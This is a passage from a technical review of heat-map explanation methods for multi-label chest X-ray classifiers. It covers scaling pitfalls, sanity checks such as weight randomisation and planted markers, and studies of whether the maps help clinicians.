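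One label's Grad-CAM map has to be subtracted from the other's before the ReLU and normalisation. Subtraction also works for LIME if both labels use the same altered copies of the image and include all regions, and for SHAP if they use the same regions, baseline and samples. The result explains why the network scored effusion higher than atelectasis, but not why either score was high, because subtraction removes the white area that accounted for most of both scores.

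Similar maps for two labels can also be correct. Consolidation is a kind of lung opacity, so both maps should highlight the same patch. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) makes the same point about satellite images. If one kind of land influences two labels, both maps will highlight it, and a test that favors dissimilar maps will give a faithful method a lower score.

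Overlap in the image causes a similar problem even for labels that use different features. An X-ray flattens the chest into two dimensions, so a catheter and an effusion at different depths can occupy the same grid cells. A layer with a finer grid can separate findings that lie side by side, but not ones that overlap.

### Scaling each map to its own maximum

If the catheter activation in the 2 by 2 example were 0.04 instead of 4, the device logit would fall from 2 to 0.02 and the probability from 0.88 to about 0.5, but the normalised device map would look the same. This problem affects any method that scales each map separately, and it is most misleading when several maps are shown side by side, because people compare their brightness.

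One remedy is to put all the maps on a common scale, but this can make a label look weaker because it covers a larger area. Klotz and colleagues show a satellite image with a large area of farmland and a small urban area. The network gave the two labels similar scores, but the raw LRP values reached 0.18 for the urban label and only 0.02 for farmland. LRP divides a label's score among the pixels, so a label that covers more ground gets less per pixel.

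SHAP values and Grad-CAM maps from a pooled head also add up to a total. Suppose an effusion adds 4 to its logit through ten equal cells, and a pacemaker adds 4 to the device logit through one. Each effusion cell then has a value of 0.4, and the pacemaker cell has a value of 4. On a common scale, the effusion would be a tenth as bright as the pacemaker, although both findings matter equally to their own labels.

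It is usually better to keep the separate scales and print each label's probability and largest raw value beside its map, so that readers can see both where the evidence is and how strong it is. Guided Backpropagation's raw values are not shares of the score, so for that method only the probability is useful.

### Maps for labels the network rejects

Software can produce a map for any label, including one that the network considers absent. Draelos and Carin illustrate the result with two imaginary maps of four cells each:

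| | Raw values | Sum | After ReLU and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label correctly rejected | −3, 1, −4, 1 | −5 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Label wrongly accepted | 2, −1, 4, 2 | 7 | 0.5, 0, 1, 0.5 |

If these sums are the logits, the probabilities are 0.007 and 0.999. Yet the rejected label's map has two fully bright cells and the accepted label's has one. A bright area shows the strongest evidence within that map, which may still be very weak. Draelos and Carin found little pattern in the maps for a real CT scan without any of the labelled abnormalities.

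The problem can affect all four methods, but it is especially easy to run into with the LIME package, which explains the five highest-scoring labels by default. If an X-ray has one finding and the network correctly predicts only that one, at least four of the five maps are for labels predicted to be absent.

A sensible default is to show maps only for labels that score above their cut-off. *PulmoSight-XAI* set a separate cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9 for each label, because 0.5 works poorly for rare findings. A probability of 0.3 could therefore mean "present" for one label and "absent" for another. Maps of rejected labels are still worth making when a radiologist sees a finding that the network missed, as long as the caption gives the score.

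### Evidence against a label

In the rejected label's map, the −3 and −4 decide the result, but the ReLU sets both to zero, leaving only the two cells with weak evidence in favour. Someone who wants to know why the network missed a pneumothorax would not see the negative evidence that caused the miss.

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM normally apply this final ReLU, and the LIME package hides negative regions by default, but the negative values still exist and the software can display them. SHAP values also have signs, which a plot can keep. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients inside the network, so changing the display can't recover them.

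The same structure can count for one label and against another. A pacemaker might add 5 to the support devices logit and subtract 2 from the lung lesion logit, because the network has learned that metal isn't a nodule. Grad-CAM's ReLU would hide the pacemaker on the lung lesion map.

A map with two colours, one for each sign, and zero in the middle solves this problem. Printing the positive and negative totals, which are 2 and −7 for the rejected label, also helps. Alam and colleagues got a blank Grad-CAM map for lung opacity on one X-ray, despite a probability of 0.58. A signed map would have shown whether the values were negative or zero. Negative values from LIME and KernelSHAP need more caution because they can come from a fill colour that resembles the finding.

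### Hiding one region changes several labels

LIME and KernelSHAP hide whole regions, and a region can contain more than one finding. In the masking example from the LIME section, the effusion logit was 2 and the device logit was 1 on the full image. Hiding things changes them as follows:

| What is hidden | Effusion logit | Device logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | −3 | 0 |
| Catheter | −2 | −4 |
| One superpixel containing both | −4 | −4 |

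If the fluid and the catheter share a superpixel, that superpixel gets the same value for both labels. The labels then appear to rely on the same evidence, although the fluid has no effect on the device score. More copies won't help, because no copy hides one without the other. The superpixel has to be split, for example along the outline of the catheter.

The network computes every label's logit for each copy anyway, so they are all worth keeping. A table with a row for each region and a column for each label shows relationships that are hard to see in separate maps. Here, the catheter's row shows that it affects both labels.

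The fill used to mask a region can also change the scores of several labels at once. A black patch over an effusion may lower the effusion score and raise the pneumothorax score, because air is black on an X-ray. The pneumothorax map would then show the fluid as strong evidence against pneumothorax, even though much of the effect came from the black fill rather than from hiding the fluid.

Covering part of an image with a black patch can have unpredictable effects. When Klotz and colleagues covered part of the farmland in a satellite image, the farmland probability rose from 0.90 to 0.99 (a logit increase from 2.2 to 4.6). A map based on this result would count the covered farmland as evidence against the farmland label. Even with most of the image covered, the probability was 0.38. Studies of medical images generally report how hiding a region affects the label they are explaining, not the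 other labels, so it is unclear how much the other labels change on X-rays.

### One guided map for every label

Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for every label, so the picture's caption shouldn't name a specific one. The similarity is clear when comparing maps for two unrelated labels on the same X-ray.

Many published figures make it hard to notice when a guided map doesn't depend on the label. In *PulmoSight-XAI*, for example, each row of the figures shows one case explained for one label. In this layout, such a map would look just as convincing as a label-specific one.

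### Maps that spread into other findings

*PulmoSight-XAI* reports a multi-label failure in which the highlights for lung lesion and pneumonia spread into areas with other findings. The paper attributes this to the rarity of these labels. Its training loss was meant to compensate for that rarity but apparently didn't fully do so.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Lung lesion is positive in 12% of the frontal training images and pneumonia in 13%, but pneumothorax is positive in only 8%, and according to the paper, the pneumothorax maps followed the edge of the lung. Shared features are at least as plausible a cause. Pneumonia can look like consolidation or edema, and a lung lesion also appears as a white patch, whereas a pneumothorax is dark.

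The paper doesn't score its maps with IoU or hit rate, and it lists this among its limitations. It still concludes that the network relies on relevant anatomy rather than confounders, which a selection of unscored maps can't establish. The figures also omit two of the 14 labels, including support devices, which would be the most useful label for checking whether effusion maps mark drains.

The maps also come from individual networks, DenseNet-201 for the frontal views and two others for the side views. The main results, AUCs of 0.932 and 0.915, are for the full ensemble, so the maps don't explain the predictions behind those scores.

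### Competing labels in satellite images

Satellite images often have several labels too, such as forest, farmland and water. Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos (2021), in *Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods for multi-label deep learning classification tasks*, tested ten methods on two large collections of these images. They looked at straightforward predictions, images with competing labels, and misclassified images. Overall, they found occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME the most interpretable and reliable. None of the three gave fine detail, and occlusion and LIME took much more computation than Grad-CAM.

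Klotz and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM struggles when an image has several labels, but the problem they describe involves two places that affect the same label by different amounts. Grad-CAM averages those amounts into one weight. HiResCAM removes this error, which can't occur at the last layer of a network with a pooled head. The favourable results and the criticism can therefore both be right, for different networks.

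The satellite evidence is encouraging for findings in different parts of the chest, such as an enlarged heart and a nodule at the top of a lung. It is less relevant to findings that overlap. A coarse map can separate fields from towns because they lie next to each other, but it may not separate a catheter from the effusion behind it.

### Training each map to stay in its own box

Another approach is to train the network so that its maps highlight the right regions. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, do this with the boxes that radiologists drew around findings in VinDr-CXR. They make a separate Grad-CAM map for each finding that is present and compare it only with that finding's boxes. If training combined the boxes of all findings, it could reward an effusion map for highlighting an enlarged heart.

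They scale each map from 0 to 1 and discard values below 0.5. With $G$ for what remains and $M$ equal to 1 inside the label's boxes and 0 outside, the penalty is

$$\ell = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}}$$

Suppose an effusion map has values of 1 and 0.8 inside the effusion box, 0.6 on the heart and 0.4 on the shoulder. The 0.4 is excluded, so the penalty is 1 − 1.8/2.4 = 0.25. If the heart's box were also counted, the penalty would be 0. The training loss adds these penalties to the ordinary classification loss, averaging them first within each label and then across labels so that common findings don't dominate.

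Faruqui and Dubey trained one CNN, EfficientNet-B1, and three transformers on 12,000 X-rays with 14 possible findings. Of the 1,500 test X-rays, 440 had at least one finding, with about 3.5 each. Their alignment score is the average share of a map's total highlight that falls inside the label's own boxes. The F1 score here pools the decisions for all labels:

| Network | Alignment before | Alignment after | Gain | F1 before | F1 after |
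|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.625 | 0.485 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.551 | 0.499 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.403 | 0.343 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.570 | 0.475 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

The gains in alignment are large, and most of them appeared at a tenth of the full penalty weight. The changes in F1 are small and could be noise, because the team trained each version only once. The maps can also put more highlight inside the boxes without reaching more of them. For ViT-B/16, the share of boxes with some strong highlight hardly changed, from 0.539 to 0.548. Guidance helped least with boxes much smaller than a grid cell.

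### Better reasoning or better-trained maps?

The evidence that training improved reasoning is stronger for the CNN than for the two ViT networks. The CNN's maps come from the features just before global average pooling, where Grad-CAM shows what each cell contributes to the score. Training therefore seems to have changed which cells the positive evidence comes from, and not just how the maps look. The ViT maps come from before the last transformer block, where Grad-CAM doesn't necessarily show each cell's contribution, so their gains are weaker evidence. Swin-B is closer to the CNN in this respect because its maps come from its final stage.

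But a cell inside the box can contain information from outside it. EfficientNet has blocks that average each channel over the whole image and use the result to rescale the channels. Transformers exchange information between all parts of the image. Either kind of network could detect a drain near the shoulder and use it to strengthen the cells inside the effusion box. The map would then look perfect even though the network still relied on the shortcut. The penalty also wouldn't apply to a drain that lies inside the box.

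The 0.5 threshold also means that the penalty ignores faint highlights outside the box. EfficientNet-B1 has a 32 by 32 grid at the image size used. One cell of 1 inside the box and 400 cells of 0.4 outside it would give a penalty of zero, although more than 99% of the highlight would be outside. The alignment score counts faint values, so its rise to 0.625 shows that the network did more than keep values outside the box below the threshold. On average, more than a third of the highlight still lies outside the boxes.

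The penalty and the alignment score also apply only to findings that are present. Neither shows whether the network uses better evidence when it predicts a finding that is absent, which is when a shortcut is most harmful.

Classification results don't settle the question either. When Draelos and Carin trained their CT network with the mask loss, the median AUC over 80 labels fell from 0.709 to 0.682, and the AUC for consolidation fell from 0.738 to 0.678. They suggest that the original network may have been "cheating" by using correlated findings or scanner artefacts, in which case a lower score would be a good sign. They also suggest that their software, which identified the lungs as dark areas, may have left diseased white lung outside the allowed region. The mask loss would then have penalised the network for using the right evidence.

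Scores also need careful interpretation when they come from the same explanation method used to train the network. The mask loss was built on HiResCAM maps and improved them far more than the Grad-CAM maps, although Grad-CAM is unreliable on that network. Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM for both training and scoring, and they acknowledge that their results don't establish causal faithfulness.

A more convincing test would measure something the training didn't directly reward. For example, guidance might lower the effusion scores of patients who have a drain but no fluid, without lowering the scores of patients who have fluid. That result would be hard to explain as a change in the maps alone.

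## Checking a map before relying on it

A heat map can look convincing and still be unstable, unrelated to its label or wrong about what the network used. Six checks catch most of these faults. The first four need only the trained network and some images, the fifth needs a second round of training, and the sixth needs radiologists' outlines, so it makes sense to do them in this order.

### 1. Repeat the run with new random seeds

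LIME, KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP rely on random samples, so their maps can vary between runs. To measure this variation, one can make the map ten times with different seeds, keeping the regions, the baseline and the number of samples fixed, and compute each region's mean and standard deviation. A standard deviation close to the size of the region's mean is a warning, as is a top region that changes from run to run.

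Suppose one region averages 0.60 and another 0.52, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.07 across single runs, so roughly one run in eight puts them in the wrong order. Averaging the ten maps cuts each region's standard deviation to about 0.016 and makes a reversal very unlikely.

Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation have no sampling noise, so they pass this check automatically. For them, the relevant seed is the one that set the network's initial weights. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained three models five times each, changing only the initial weights. The overlap between the maps and experts' outlines on CheXpert images varied substantially from run to run.

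Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) directly compared the maps of retrained networks in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They tested eight methods, including Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM but not LIME or SHAP. They used 10,675 chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia, with separate single-label networks for each finding. They trained Inception v3 twice and compared the two networks' maps using SSIM, on which identical maps score 1.

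XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over regions, was the most repeatable method, scoring 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation both scored below 0.5 for pneumothorax and above 0.5 for pneumonia. By comparison, two networks trained to outline pneumothoraces agreed with each other, scoring 0.976.

Two equally accurate networks can use different evidence, so their maps may both be right even if they disagree. But anyone who sees only one map should know that a retrained network might have highlighted a different area.

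A stable map is not necessarily faithful. In the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, Grad-CAM and a smoothed form of integrated gradients had the same average rank on photographs with one of the transformers, but slight noise in the image changed Grad-CAM's maps nearly three times as much as the other method's.

### 2. Randomise the weights

You can check a map by replacing the weights of the last linear layer with random numbers of similar size, making the map for the same label again, and computing the rank correlation between the old and new maps. This is repeated with about five sets of random weights. With a pooled head, randomising only the explained label's own weights is enough, because no other weights in that layer affect its logit. The next step is to randomise the earlier layers too, working from the output towards the image.

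A correlation near 1 after the first step is a clear warning, because the map has barely changed even though the network can no longer detect the finding.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran this test on ten variants of class activation mapping, using 60 brain MRI scans. After they randomised only the last layer, the correlations with the original maps included:

| Method | Correlation with the original map |
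|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM (their own method) | 0.280 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |

Eigen-CAM had to score 1, because it shows the main pattern in the feature maps and never uses the last layer. LayerCAM weights each cell by its own gradient but keeps only positive gradients. Over many channels, random positive weights average out, so the map is close to a plain sum of the feature maps. This probably explains much of the Grad-CAM++ result too.

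LayerCAM also had the highest hit rate of the existing methods on these scans, at 30.7%, so a good localisation score doesn't rule out this fault.

Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM maps depend on what the convolutions have learned, but very little, or in Eigen-CAM's case not at all, on the label. Both methods' correlations fell to about 0.55 when the middle layers were randomised too, whereas an edge detector's output wouldn't change however much of the network was random. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they describe the two methods as resembling edge detectors.

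The methods at the bottom of the table are too close to rank. The paper reports absolute correlations, which average above zero even for unrelated maps. Unrelated maps of 64 independent cells would average about 0.1, and smooth maps would score higher because neighbouring cells have similar values. Grad-CAM's 0.330 may be close to what an unrelated map would score.

Arun and colleagues randomised all the weights in Inception v3 and used a different cut-off. A method passed if its maps from before and after randomisation were less similar than its maps for pairs of different X-rays. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed for both findings. XRAI failed for both, which makes its repeatability less impressive, because maps that hardly depend on the weights will change little when the model is retrained.

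Guided Backpropagation's pass seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, whose guided maps didn't visibly change. But the cut-off is fairly lenient, because chest X-rays of different patients look alike and their maps often will too. Randomising every layer also doesn't show what happens when only the last layer changes, which is where the labels differ. Arun and colleagues also found that, for pneumonia, guided maps from a random network matched radiologists' boxes about as well as those from the trained network.

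Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* randomised three networks layer by layer, found that their Grad-CAM maps changed, and concluded that the maps give reliable insight into what drives the predictions. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Grad-CAM would probably also pass on a network whose head weights each location separately, and on such a network Grad-CAM's averaging step can highlight places that lowered the score.

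### 3. Correlate the maps of different labels

One check is to compute, for each image, the rank correlation between every pair of maps for labels that score above their cut-offs. The calculation should use only raw values from inside the body, because the black border around the patient is near zero in most maps and makes them seem more alike. The next step is to average the correlations for each pair of labels over a hundred or so images.

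For LIME and KernelSHAP, a natural baseline is the correlation between two maps of the same label made with different seeds. If that correlation is 0.95 and the effusion and cardiomegaly maps correlate at 0.60, the maps differ by label. If both correlations are about 0.60, the two labels' maps differ no more than repeat runs do, and any visible difference could be noise. Each map needs its own random copies of the image, because maps made from the same copies can share some of their noise.

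Grad-CAM gives the same map every time it is run on the same image and label, so the check has to compare its maps for different labels. Maps for consolidation and lung opacity should look alike, but if the maps for pneumothorax and cardiomegaly correlate just as strongly, that is a warning. Guided Backpropagation usually fails this check.

A high correlation between two labels' maps can also be correct, because with a pooled head, labels with similar weights in the last layer should get similar maps. If the weights are very different and the maps are still nearly identical, the mapping method is more likely the cause. A low correlation by itself is weak evidence that the maps are correct, since two maps of pure noise are also uncorrelated.

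### 4. Hide the marked region and record every logit

One way to check a map is to hide the tenth of the image that it scores highest, run the network again, and record the change in all the logits. Repeating this with an area of the same size and shape over comparable anatomy that the map doesn't mark, such as the same part of the other lung, shows how much of the change comes from simply covering part of the image.

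Suppose an effusion map marks the base of the left lung, and the network gives these logits:

| What is hidden | Effusion logit | Support devices logit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| The area marked on the effusion map | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| The same area of the right lung | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Hiding the marked area lowers the effusion logit by 0.4, but the control lowers it by 0.3. The support devices logit falls by 3.0 when the marked area is hidden and by 0.1 with the control. The effusion map has therefore marked evidence for a device and almost none for effusion. Someone who recorded only the effusion result would see its probability fall from 0.88 to 0.83 and might take that as mild support for the map.

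The method may depend too little on the label, or the area may contain a tube that the network uses only for the device label. The cause may also be a software mistake. For example, if the code's list of labels is off by one, each map explains the label next to the intended one, and few other checks would reveal this.

The marked area can matter to the effusion label even if hiding it lowers another logit more. If the effusion logit had fallen by 2 and the device logit by 3, the area would matter to both. Logits for different labels can also have different spreads, so a fall of 3 may be routine for one label and unusually large for another. Comparing falls in the same logit avoids this problem. Over a set of images, hiding the area marked for effusion should lower the effusion logit more than hiding an equal area marked for any other label. Exceptions are worth examining because a shortcut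 shared by two labels can also cause them.

If the evidence is repeated elsewhere, as with fluid on both sides, the logit may barely fall when the marked area is hidden, even if the map is right. The opposite test hides everything except the marked area and can show that this area is enough to raise the score. Both tests should use a different fill from the one used to make the map.

Hiding compact areas rather than scattered pixels also helps. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared two versions of their own method on brain MRI. The version with finer maps had a higher hit rate (43.3% against 25.8%) but a worse deletion score (0.510 against 0.453, where lower is better). They explain that removing scattered pixels damages an image less than removing one solid patch. In Kowsar and colleagues' tests on photographs, however, speckled maps scored better on deletion. A map's texture can apparently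 raise or lower its score, whether or not the map marks the right evidence.

### 5. Plant an artificial marker

The first four checks do not show what the network used. Planting a marker creates a case where the answer is known. The tester adds a small bright square, in varying positions, to 90% of the training images with an effusion and to no others, then trains a copy of the network on the modified training set.

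The first step is to confirm that the new network uses the square, by adding it to test images without an effusion and checking whether the effusion logit rises, for example from −2 to 3. If it doesn't rise, the network doesn't use the square, and a map that doesn't highlight it is correct. If it does, the next step is to make effusion maps for the marked images and count how often the highest point lies on the square, or within one cell of it for Grad-CAM.

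A low count means the method can miss a shortcut even when the network depends on it. Maps that highlight the square for labels whose logits it doesn't change are also a warning. The original network serves as a control because it never learned to use the square. If its maps highlight the square too, the method is probably responding to sharp edges, which is most likely with Guided Backpropagation.

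The other labels need care because findings occur together. If 60% of patients with atelectasis have an effusion, compared with 30% of other patients, the square will appear on 54% of the atelectasis images and 27% of the rest. The network may then use the square to predict atelectasis too, in which case the atelectasis map should show it.

The marker also gives an exact test of LIME and SHAP software. If the square is one region and the baseline is the same X-ray without the square, hiding any other region changes nothing. The square's SHAP value must therefore equal the rise in the logit, which is 5 in this example. LIME's coefficient should be almost the same.

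A method that finds a bright square may still miss a faint shortcut, or one spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's characteristic contrast. The test also uses a retrained copy of the network, so it can't show whether the network in clinical use relies on a shortcut.

### 6. Compare with radiologists' outlines

Compute the hit rate and IoU separately for each label, and group the findings by how many grid cells they cover. Beside each hit rate, give the average share of the image that the findings occupy, which is what random points would score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' results for Grad-CAM on 859 brain scans show why a single average isn't enough:

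| Tumour | Average share of image | Cells on the 8 by 8 grid | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 4.66% | 2.98 | 46.9% |
| Glioma | 3.86% | 2.47 | 9.4% |
| Pituitary tumour | 1.41% | 0.90 | 1.3% |

The overall hit rate of 19.9% isn't representative of any of the three tumour types. For pituitary tumours, Grad-CAM did no better than a random point. Tumour size doesn't fully explain the differences, because gliomas are nearly as large as meningiomas but have a fifth of their hit rate. Gliomas have blurred margins and swelling around them, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may use that swelling, which lies outside the tumour outline. If so, a map that accurately showed what the network used would count as a miss.

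A similar check for the whole map is to compare the share of its highlight that falls inside a lesion with the share of the image that the lesion covers, as *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* does. The paper warns that even good results on such measures aren't evidence that a map identifies clinically meaningful structures.

A stricter comparison is with the average outline. Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines in their training and validation sets into one picture, which is the same for every patient and uses no network. They scored it and the maps by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the outline ranks above every pixel outside it:

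| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI scored higher than the average outline, and it had failed the randomisation test. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation did not differ significantly from the average outline for pneumothorax and scored lower for pneumonia. A map that scores no higher than the average outline is little evidence of where the finding is in a particular patient. Arun and colleagues recommend training a detection or segmentation network if location is the goal. This is sound advice, but that network's outline doesn't explain the original classifier's prediction.

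False alarms have no finding to outline, so studies often leave them out of the hit rate, but a clinician looking at a map doesn't know which predictions are false. If a network makes 100 positive predictions, 70 of them correct, and 42 maps hit the finding, the hit rate is 0.60 for correct predictions and 0.42 for all the maps a clinician would see. Recording what each false alarm's map marks can also help find shortcuts. If 20 of the 30 mark a chest tube, there is good reason to suspect that the network uses the tube as a shortcut.

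### Do heat maps help clinicians?

A map that passes all six checks may still not improve diagnoses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with 861 clinicians in total and a median of ten per study. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it and improved decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI advice, and just two of those found that they did.

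The 23 favourable results on decisions overstate the benefit of maps, because the review counts some studies in which most of the improvement came from the AI's prediction. In one, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, then with a gradient-based map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The last increase, about seven of 875 readings, wasn't statistically significant. When the neurosurgeons changed a decision after seeing the map, they changed it for the worse 31% of the time.

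Ud Din and colleagues describe the routine use of Grad-CAM in an emergency department, where 45 physicians received the maps with AI predictions for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

The best evidence on wrong advice comes from a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the AI advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

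| AI advice | Prediction only | Prediction and image-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, explanations recovered only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped modestly but clearly didn't undo the damage. The biased models were in effect a planted marker test for people, and the clinicians still followed the advice even though the maps revealed the shortcut. According to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the experiment, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

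Marking a location on an image can make physicians agree with the AI faster, whether or not the AI is right. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. As an explanation, some physicians saw boxes around the relevant areas, and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could be due to chance.

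Physicians who saw boxes accepted the advice faster, including when it was wrong. But the type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt, so asking them wouldn't have revealed the boxes' influence. The experiment can't show whether a network's own heat map is better than no map, because radiologists drew the boxes to imitate a good AI system and every physician saw some kind of explanation.

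Two other results conflict. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps didn't reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those maps by hand, so poor map quality probably doesn't explain the result. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes a pilot trial in which radiologists looked for lung lesions under time pressure. Those who saw a heat map as well as a probability accepted correct AI output more often and were better at overriding incorrect output. The trial was a pilot with a single task, so it carries less weight than the larger experiments, but it suggests that maps can help in some settings.

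Clinicians may also find heat maps hard to understand. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 participants, mostly physicians with some medical students. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the understandability of heat maps at 2.73, lower than no explanation (3.24) or simple boxes (3.67). Across all the explanation types, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. But each participant saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per type, so a difficult case could account for some of the differences.

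A study's measure of accuracy can also be hard to separate from agreement with the AI. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a breast cancer study, counted participants as choosing the AI's diagnosis if their agreement with it was above neutral. Only those who disagreed picked a diagnosis themselves. Someone who leaned slightly towards wrong advice was therefore scored as making the wrong diagnosis.

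*Fool Me Once?* (2024) offers a plausible reason for the mixed results. Explanations helped its participants when the explanation and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong. Participants did worse when correct advice came with a poor explanation, and a correct explanation misled them into agreeing with wrong advice. For example, if a network labels an effusion on an X-ray as pneumonia, a map that accurately marks the white patch at the base of the lung makes the wrong label more believable.

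A hospital can test whether the maps help its own readers before introducing them. Two comparable groups read the same X-rays with the network's predictions, but only one group sees the maps. The set needs enough X-rays with wrong predictions to report readers' accuracy on those separately, because overall accuracy can rise even if the maps make readers less accurate when the network is wrong.
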